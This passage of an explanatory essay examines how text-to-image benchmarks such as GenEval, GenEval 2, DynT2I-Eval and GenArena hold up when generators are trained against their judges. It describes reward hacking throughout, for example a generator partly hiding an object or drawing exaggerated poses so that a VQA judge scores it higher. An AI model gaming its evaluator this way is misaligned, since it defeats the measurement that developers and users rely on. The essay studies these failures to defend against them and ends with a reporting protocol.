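GenEval can still reveal large differences between generators that were not trained against a similar judge. Bagel leads Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 34 points, which is far too much for detector errors to explain, and human raters found an even larger gap. A lead of less than about nine points between recent models is weak evidence that one is better, since GenEval's error differed by that much between Bagel and Gemini.

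GenEval is also useful as a held-out test for models trained on a different reward. For example, the 12-point drop in FLUX.1-dev's score after DanceGRPO training is a good reason to look for lost skills, although a change in style could explain part of it. Garish colors might cause errors in the color check even when the right objects are present.

Researchers who study training methods can still use GenEval as a convenient reward that needs no human raters. The number of training steps a method needs to reach a score of 0.95 shows how efficiently it raises this reward. Separate tests can then measure how much of the gain comes from images that match their prompts more accurately.

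People can also check a high-scoring model's rejected images by hand, since a score of 90% leaves only about 220. Checking a random sample of the accepted images too would let them estimate how often GenEval wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts images. A full audit with three judgments on each of 553 images would take 1,659 annotations and cost only about $1,000 at the price Ghosh and colleagues paid in 2023.

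## How can a benchmark withstand direct optimization?

GenEval's templates and scoring software are public, so any developer can write more prompts of the same kind and train on the score. Developers can train for its successors too. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) trains a model on prompts from GenEval's official scripts, using Flow-GRPO's reward. It also trains for two newer benchmarks, GenEval++ and TIIF-Bench, and takes a reward from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which answers questions about each image. Designers of a new benchmark should therefore expect developers to optimize for it, and consider what an optimizer could still exploit under each design choice.

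### Longer prompts

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 after auditing the original. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. The templates combine 40 objects, half outside COCO's classes, with 18 attributes (colors, materials and patterns), numbers from two to seven, six positions and three verbs. One ten-atom prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

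An image counts as correct only if every atom is correct. People checked images for half of the prompts, atom by atom. Qwen-Image with expanded prompts did best, getting 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the prompts.

Multiplication explains most of this difference. If each atom has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others, a prompt with n atoms succeeds with probability pⁿ. Even at 90% per atom, a ten-atom prompt succeeds only about a third of the time:

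0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With p = 85.3%, the formula averages 38% over the eight prompt lengths, close to Qwen-Image's actual result. It works less well for the longest prompts. This table compares the formula's predictions with the human results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which got 84.4% of atoms right on the original prompts. Each human result is based on 50 images.

| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
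|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if atoms were independent | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |
| Correct according to people | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |

Long prompts seem to make each atom harder. Gemini got 99% of objects right but only 70% of counts and positions. Multiplying its average success rates for the skills in the flamingo prompt gives 22%, but it scored only 4% on prompts of that length. One likely reason is that a long prompt gives the model more chances to attach an attribute to the wrong object, which Kamath and colleagues found to be a common error.

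Longer prompts delay saturation, but because the success rates of individual atoms multiply, small gains per atom can quickly use up the room for improvement. Raising the success rate per atom from 90% to 97% would raise the success rate on a ten-atom prompt from 35% to 74%. Longer prompts also don't stop a developer from training on similar ones. They don't make the benchmark less reproducible, since the prompts stay fixed and public.

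### One question per atom

A judge for these prompts must be able to find one wrong detail among ten. GenEval 2's judge, Soft-TIFA, asks a VQA model one question about each atom. It builds the questions from the same templates as the prompts, so it covers every atom, whereas TIFA relies on a language model that may skip parts of a long prompt. Soft-TIFA then reads off the probability p_i that the VQA model gives to each correct answer and combines the N probabilities in two ways:

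arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

In one example, FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong number of both objects for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The VQA model assigned probabilities below one in ten million to each of the two correct numbers, and 0.99 to the correct answer for each of the other five questions. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, the share of atoms the picture got right. The geometric mean is only 0.01, because even one very low probability pulls it down. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate whether the image matches the whole prompt.

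With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VQA model, a correct image outscored an incorrect one 94.5% of the time under the geometric mean and 92.4% of the time under VQAScore (a measure called AUROC). The gap was wider with older VQA models.

| VQA model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4 | 94.5 |

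Older VQA models may simply be weaker, so this table alone doesn't show drift. Better evidence is that VQAScore's accuracy fell for generators newer than its VQA model. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that narrow questions make the VQA model less sensitive to changes in image style, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period. Soft-TIFA's advantage also depends on the VQA model. With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better, 91.2% against 90.6%.

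AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even if the scores are wrong. On the original prompts, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was 44.6 for Gemini, while people judged 31.0% of its images correct. For Qwen-Image, the figures were 33.8 and 26.8%. Gemini therefore led by 11 points on Soft-TIFA but by only 4 in human judgments.

The geometric mean can produce such overestimates because of how it treats uncertainty. Suppose a picture of "a brown dog left of two white cups" shows three cups, and the VQA model gives "two" a probability of 0.05 and the other five correct answers 0.99 each. The geometric mean is 0.60, although the picture is wrong. If the generator partly hides one cup behind the dog and the probability of "two" rises to 0.20, the score rises to 0.76. Training would reinforce this change even though the picture still shows three cups.

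Per-atom judging prevents a good overall impression from hiding a missing detail, but it doesn't correct the VQA model's own errors. For example, people accepted 65% of the verbs drawn by four recent generators, while Soft-TIFA gave those verbs an average score of 31.4. A generator trained on Soft-TIFA might therefore learn exaggerated poses that the VQA model recognizes more readily. There is also no question to check that a picture of "a dog" contains only one, because the word "a" doesn't count as an atom.

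GenEval 2's judge runs on an open VQA model, so anyone can download it to repeat the evaluation, but they can also use it as a reward when training an image generator.

### Training on GenEval 2

Nine months after GenEval 2 appeared, *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) used the benchmark's scoring method to train two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. The same frozen model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was the judge in both training and testing.

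The researchers kept the training prompts separate from the test prompts. They used a program to assemble 1,024 training prompts from objects, counts, attributes and relations. None matched a test prompt, even after the researchers normalized the wording. They chose settings and checkpoints using another 256 prompts, so the test prompts played no part in those decisions. But they deliberately gave the training prompts the same kind of structure as GenEval 2's.

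CAST modifies Flow-GRPO to calculate a separate advantage for each atom instead of one for the whole image. It then finds the region that belongs to each atom using the judge's attention, a measure of which parts of the image the judge draws on. If a picture has the right number of cows but too many clocks, the update can strengthen the part with the cows and weaken the part with the clocks. CAST adds random noise only during early denoising steps, when the layout takes shape.

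The table shows average scores over four sets of random seeds. Qwen-Image-Bench is a separate benchmark of overall image quality with 1,000 prompts.

| Training | FLUX.2-dev, GenEval 2 | FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image-Bench | Qwen-Image-2512, GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image-2512, Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 52.8 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| Flow-GRPO, aesthetic reward | 81.9 | 53.3 | 77.9 | 50.1 |
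| Flow-GRPO, GenEval 2 reward | 84.5 | 52.7 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 53.4 | 80.8 | 51.3 |

These GenEval 2 scores appear to be arithmetic means, which is why they are so high. In Mun and colleagues' test, FLUX.2-dev's geometric mean was only 42.1.

CAST raised both models' scores by 2.8 points and their counting scores by about 5. These gains are small, but training used only 2,048 images and about 33 GPU-hours per model, compared with roughly 2,000 GPU-hours for the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint. The experiment shows that GenEval 2 works as a training signal, but not how far a longer run could raise the score.

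Before training, FLUX.2-dev already averaged at least 0.95 on 18.8% of the benchmark's prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512 did so on 11.6%. By the judge's scores, the models had practically solved these prompts, because a prompt has at most ten atoms and getting one wrong every time would normally keep the score at about 0.9 or below.

Yu and Lu therefore also report results for 50 hard prompts. They picked the 100 prompts on which the untrained FLUX.2-dev's scores varied most from image to image, and kept the 50 with the lowest average scores. On this subset, CAST's gain was 1.93 times Flow-GRPO's with the same reward when training FLUX.2-dev, and 3.07 times when training Qwen-Image-2512. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it favors prompts that the model sometimes gets right, which gives training successes to reinforce. Yu and Lu also used the same judge's scores to select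 the prompts, train the models and measure the gains.

Qwen-Image-Bench scores rose by about 0.6 points for both models, which is evidence against a serious loss of quality. But a test of overall quality can't show whether people would find the counts more accurate. That requires human raters or a held-out judge that checks counts, and Yu and Lu report no results from either.

### Fresh and private prompts

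Another defense is to write new prompts for every test. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 14,845 long image descriptions into parts such as subject, surroundings, lighting and camera angle. A program recombines the parts according to fixed rules, and a language model turns each combination into a prompt. Each prompt used to test faithfulness comes with a checklist. The rules allow about a trillion combinations, far too many to memorize.

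To test the benefit, the researchers drew four sets of 500 prompts, A to D. They tried 26 combinations of inference settings for SD3.5-M and chose the one with the highest VQAScore on set A. On the other three sets, this combination ranked 22nd out of 26 on average, and its gain over the default settings was only about 6% of the gain on set A. When a second judge did the scoring, the combination that scored highest on set A ranked about 19th on the other sets.

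All four sets came from the same program, so a real improvement should have carried over from set A to the others. Tuning on set A had mostly found settings that happened to suit its 500 prompts. New prompts exposed this, but they wouldn't necessarily expose a generator that had adapted to the judge. Wang and colleagues tuned only inference settings, without training a model. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval without training on its test prompts, because the templates and the detector were the same in training and testing. A developer who knows the rules of DynT2I-Eval could generate unlimited training prompts.

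Changing the prompts also makes results harder to compare. If two models would each succeed on half of all possible prompts but are tested on different sets of 500, chance alone can put their scores six points apart. DynT2I-Eval avoids this by giving both models in a comparison the same new prompts and updating a running rating. Ranking 12 models took about 48 hours for each of the three qualities it measures, and adding a new model requires about 450 images. To let others repeat a past round, the organizers would have to publish its prompts, seeds and images.

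Keeping the prompts private gives more protection. If the templates are secret too, developers can't easily train on close imitations. But the judge still makes errors, and repeated submissions leak information about the test. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

Keeping a test set private also prevents outsiders from finding ambiguous prompts or wrong verdicts, so they have to trust the organizer. Publishing each private set when a new one replaces it would let outsiders check it later, but it would also make the old set available for training.

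### Held-out and rotating judges

Fresh prompts work best with a judge that was not used in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule to models that answer questions about images, using Qwen3-VL-235B as a judge only during evaluation. One of its measures counts the hacks among only those answers that the training reward rated above the earlier model's. The same check would suit image generators, with an independent judge assessing how many of the pictures that received higher rewards are actually better than the earlier model's.

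Benchmark organizers can't stop developers from privately training on a public judge. They could instead rotate judges and announce the choice only after developers have submitted their models. This would make it harder to exploit one judge's peculiarities, but not errors that all the judges share.

Shared errors are a serious concern because many current judges belong to the same model family. GenEval 2 and GenArena, a benchmark for image editing, use versions of Qwen3-VL, and DynT2I-Eval checks faithfulness with a judge based on Qwen3.5. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained small judges that write their own questions for any prompt. They report better overall agreement with people than earlier judges across 11 datasets. But the training examples came from Qwen3-VL-235B, so replacing Soft-TIFA with DynEval may preserve some of the same errors.

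Checks that developers add against hacking can share this weakness. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to check both for the requested items and for signs of hacking. If that model misses an extra cup, neither part of the reward corrects the error.

Hong and colleagues found that even unrelated judges can miss the same defects, so a good rotation would include different kinds of judge as well as different model families.

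Some researchers already test on several judges. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) trains a FLUX.2 model on four rewards, including GenEval, and also reports GenEval 2 and other scores that were not part of the reward. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, trained Bagel, which can both generate and interpret images, on a reward that measures how well a model can recover the prompt from the picture:

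reward = average of log P(next word of the prompt | earlier words, image)

They tested the result on five benchmarks that use other scoring methods. Bagel's GenEval score rose by 4.3 points when a Qwen3-VL model computed the reward and by 5.5 when Bagel's own image-understanding component did. On GenEval 2, the version trained with Bagel's own rewards scored 2.1 points higher than the version trained with the best external judge. GenEval 2 normally uses a Qwen3-VL judge, so training on a judge closely related to the benchmark's can't explain that lead.

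When a benchmark rotates its judge, the old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. To link them, the organizers need to run both judges on the same images at least once. They can archive open models so that the old judge remains available. Closed models are less dependable, and Kamath and colleagues warn that GPT-4o keeps changing and that its owner could withdraw it.

### Comparing images in pairs

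A judge may score pictures inconsistently even when it can identify the better of two. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenArena* by having the same models score pictures separately and compare them side by side. On text-to-image pairs from GenAI-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with human choices 49.1% of the time when scoring and 60.5% when comparing. Its side-by-side verdicts were also more consistent over five repeated runs.

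GenArena shows each pair to the judge twice, in both orders, and requires it to choose. If it picks a different picture the second time, the pair counts as a tie. Allowing the judge to declare ties itself worked badly, because it did so in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. The results then become Elo ratings R, chosen to fit

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

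For seven image-editing models, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, a public ranking based on human votes, compared with only 0.36 for separate scores. This comparison overstates the evidence for the method because it covers few models and the separate scores came from a different judge, GPT-4.1, and mostly from other papers.

Elo ratings have no maximum for models to reach, although very good models may still tie most of the time. Pairwise judging also reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for the wrong picture. Developers can train on that preference, as Pref-GRPO does by rewarding an image for the comparisons it wins. On tasks like GenArena's, even the best judge that Li and colleagues tested agreed with people on only 68% of pairs.

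With an open judge and published images, anyone can repeat the comparisons. The ratings depend on which other models take part, so a rating of 1,100 in one tournament may not mean the same in another. Publishing the result of every comparison lets others recalculate the ratings.

### Human arenas and scheduled audits

Public arenas replace the automatic judge with human voters. LMArena, Artificial Analysis's arena and GenAI-Arena show people two outputs without naming the models, and turn their votes into ratings. Human voting removes exploits that work only on software, such as a faint pattern that raises a CLIP score.

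But votes don't separate faithfulness from appearance, and DynT2I-Eval's automatic rankings suggest that the two can differ widely. Among 12 models, the old SDXL came last for matching the prompt but second for aesthetics, while FLUX.2-klein-9B came first for matching the prompt but ninth for aesthetics. A developer can also train a model to predict human preferences and optimize a generator for likely votes. Voters may then reward an image for its striking colors even when it is missing a cup that the prompt asked for.

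Arenas are also hard to reproduce because the voters, prompts and competing models change. Arena prompts may also be too easy. Li and colleagues suspect this is why their ranking matched LMArena's less well on tasks that combine several reference images.

An audit with fixed questions measures faithfulness more directly. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues had people label each atom separately, which yields up to ten labels per image. In a pilot with 200 items, all three annotators agreed 91% of the time, so the main study used one annotator per image.

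An audit can combine the judge's verdicts with a small human sample. If the judge accepts a share s of a model's images, and people find a share c_accepted of the accepted images and a share c_rejected of the rejected ones correct, the model's true accuracy is

s × c_accepted + (1 − s) × c_rejected

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a model's images. People check 200 of the accepted images and find 95% correct, then check 100 of the rejected ones and find 60% correct. Together, these results give an estimate that 91.5% of the model's images are correct, with a margin of error of about three points. Repeating this for each model shows whether the judge favors one of them.

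The number of labels needed depends on the size of the claimed gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of d, a simple comparison needs roughly

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

independent labels per model, where p is the average of the two success rates. A gain of 30 points around 50% requires only about 45 labels. A gain of five points around 70%, like CAST's gain in counting, requires more than 1,300. Judging the same prompts for both models can reduce that number.

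Audits detect both drift and adaptation to a judge, but only for the models and prompts they include. Kamath and colleagues call for continual audits because a judge that works for today's images may fail on later ones. Benchmark maintainers could require an audit whenever they add a new generator family or a model trained on a similar reward. Published images and labels let researchers test future judges, but each new generator needs new labels.

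### A reporting protocol

No benchmark can find out from a score alone how a developer trained the model. Anyone reporting a model trained on faithfulness rewards should therefore publish the following:

1. Name every judge in the reward, with its version and weight, and describe the training prompts. State whether any test judge is the same model, belongs to the same family or learned from the same labels.
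2. Remove the test prompts from training, including reordered versions, and disclose any shared templates. Choose checkpoints and settings on a separate set of prompts.
3. Compare the trained and original models on the same prompts, with the same number of images and several sets of seeds. Include the original model with stronger guidance and with best-of-N selection, and report the cost of training.
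4. Mark the score from the training judge as a training score. Beside it, give results from a held-out judge of a different kind, broken down by skill and prompt length.
5. Measure image quality and variety within each prompt separately from faithfulness.
6. Have people who don't know which model made each image check a random sample from both models, including images that the judge accepted and images that it rejected. Choose the sample size to suit the claimed gain.
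7. Release the prompts, seeds, images, judge outputs and human labels, or explain what must stay private and when it will become public.

CAST meets much of this standard. Yu and Lu separated the prompts, disclosed the shared judge, matched the seeds, and reported costs and a separate quality score. The main omissions are a held-out test of faithfulness and human labels. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the five-point gain in counting reflects correct counts.
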